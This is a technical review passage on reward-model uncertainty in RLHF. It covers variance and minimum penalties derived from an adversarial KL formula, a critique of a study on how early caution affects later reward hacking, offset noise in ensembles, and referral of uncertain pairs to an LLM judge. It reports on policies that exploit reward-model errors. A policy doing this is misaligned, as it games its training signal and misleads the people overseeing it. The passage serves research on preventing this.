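In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution $p$ and ask which single number should represent it during training.

Imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from $p$. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best choice:

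$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale, which gives low rewards more weight. Substituting that choice gives the expression on the right. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty in the policy's training.

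If the reward has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation can be worked out exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\exp\Big(-\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing $p$ keeps the adversary from changing it, and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum score.

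The two responses from the first example show how the exact formula, applied to the three scores, compares with the normal approximation.

| $\beta$ | Disputed, exact | Agreed, exact | Disputed, normal | Agreed, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.99 | 2.80 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.55 | −37.00 | −0.50 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the normal formula gives the disputed response a reward of −37, although no reward model scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that this penalty is excessive, but still recommend the normal formula as the default because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

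Hahami and colleagues' default also conflicts with what has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimisation with a KL weight of 0.01. At that weight, the formula would set $\lambda$ to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used to obtain their win rates. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's $\beta$ to differ from the policy's, which would resolve the conflict but make $\lambda$ a free choice again. Their paper contains no training experiments that could settle the question.

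The same framework can also justify rewarding uncertainty. Without an adversary, a standard Bayesian treatment averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, which gives $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, a bonus for responses on which the reward models disagree. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst case. That decision is sensible if optimisation tends to pick these responses because their scores are too high, and only experiments can show whether it does.

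### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

A KL penalty is another form of caution, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger penalty early in training can lead to more reward hacking later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They tried three values of $\beta$, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each policy on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the mean score of three reward models, each fitted to a bootstrap sample of general preference data.

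To measure damage, they took the reward models' score and the accuracy on the problems, each relative to its starting value, and added up how far the score exceeded the accuracy over training.

| $\beta$ in the first stage | Damage | Mean disagreement | Distance from reward model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | About 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | Not stated |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | About 0.163 |

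The second stage did not penalise disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show that such a penalty backfires. Disagreement and distance from the training data did give opposite signals, since the most cautious policy's responses were closest to that data, yet the three reward models disagreed about them most. Disagreement was also a poor guide to the size of the damage, which more than tripled from the middle setting to the highest while disagreement rose by 3%.

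The evidence for the main finding is weak. With only three settings, damage would rise in perfect order by chance one time in six. The damage measure is also unstable because it divides by starting values that can be close to zero. In the least cautious run, the gap between the two relative scores reached about −3 million, but the measure ignores this because it counts only positive gaps.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high $\beta$ makes the policy easier to exploit by narrowing the range of its responses. Their data show almost no narrowing. Entropy, a measure of variety in the policy's word choices, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose in the second stage. In their appendix, they also offer a proof that entropy rises with $\beta$, which contradicts this explanation. The result is a reason to test whether early caution carries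 over to later training, but it does not yet justify using less caution.

### When the penalty is noise

A penalty can only help if disagreement carries information about the response, and offsets can swamp that information. Suppose three reward models have offsets of −2, 0 and 2 on a prompt, and two equally good responses receive these scores:

| | Offsets | Rest of the scores | Total scores | Variance |
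|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | −2, 0, 2 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | −1.8, 0, 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Second response | −2, 0, 2 | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | −2.2, 0, 2.2 | 4.84 |

Without the offsets, both responses have the same mean and a variance of 0.04. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, the offsets alone wrongly put the second response 0.8 points behind. Offsets appeared to dominate the variance in the ten-model measurement by Banerjee and colleagues, so ensembles that don't correct for them risk this error in practice.

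Removing the offsets doesn't help if disputed responses are no worse than others. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy chose among 50 options whose scores had noise unrelated to their true rewards. Ordinary optimisation left the policy no better than its starting point in 16.3% of trials. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance barely changed that rate, to 16.9%, and subtracting the full variance raised it to 29.1%. Because uncertain options were as likely to be good as any others, the penalty moved the policy towards options with more certain scores and reduced its reward.

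Penalising disagreement can also discourage new kinds of good response. If a policy finds a clearer way to explain something, one reward model may score it higher while another scores it lower because it is unusual. Zhai and colleagues suggest that their penalty may have limited exploration of unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad, which would explain why the reward models' own scores fell. The penalty was still worthwhile in their experiment because the gold reward rose, but a gold reward model may also undervalue responses unlike those it was trained on.

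The penalty is therefore most likely to help under heavy optimisation, when high scores increasingly come from the errors of individual reward models. Early in training, when the policy is still close to its starting point, the reward models overrate its outputs less, and the penalty could hold back more real improvement.

### Discarding or referring flagged responses

*RewardUQ* notes that some methods filter out uncertain samples instead of penalising them. In reinforcement learning, this means leaving a flagged response out of the policy update, so the policy learns neither to produce it nor to avoid it. When an unusual response is good, filtering therefore does less harm than a penalty. But as the policy drifts, a growing share of its responses will exceed a fixed uncertainty threshold, leaving it less to learn from.

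A developer can instead let a fast reward model judge most pairs of responses, and send the pairs it is uncertain about to a strong language model that reasons about which response is better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. On reward model benchmarks, it was significantly more accurate than sending randomly chosen pairs to the same language model at the same cost. They also report that it improved RLHF when used during training.

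The comparison with random referral matters because a strong judge would raise accuracy whichever pairs it received. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of all pairs but only 55% of the most uncertain fifth, and the judge is right on 90% of pairs in any group. Referring a random fifth to the judge raises overall accuracy by 0.2 × (90 − 70) = 4 points. Referring the most uncertain fifth instead raises it by 0.2 × (90 − 55) = 7 points, and the extra 3 points come from the uncertainty estimate.

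When a disputed response is good, referring it to a strong judge works better than penalising it or filtering it out, because the judge can approve it and the policy can learn from it. A false alarm only adds another call to the judge. Xu and colleagues present their method as a way to limit these calls, since judging every response this way would be too slow and expensive during training. Another alternative is to retrain the reward model on bad responses found by adversarial search, as Bukharin and colleagues did. Most of the work this requires happens before the final policy is trained.

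Referral still works only if the judge is right where the reward models are wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that accurate judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a judge may confirm an error instead of correcting it. And if the reward models agree on a high score for a bad response, an uncertainty threshold will not send it to the judge.
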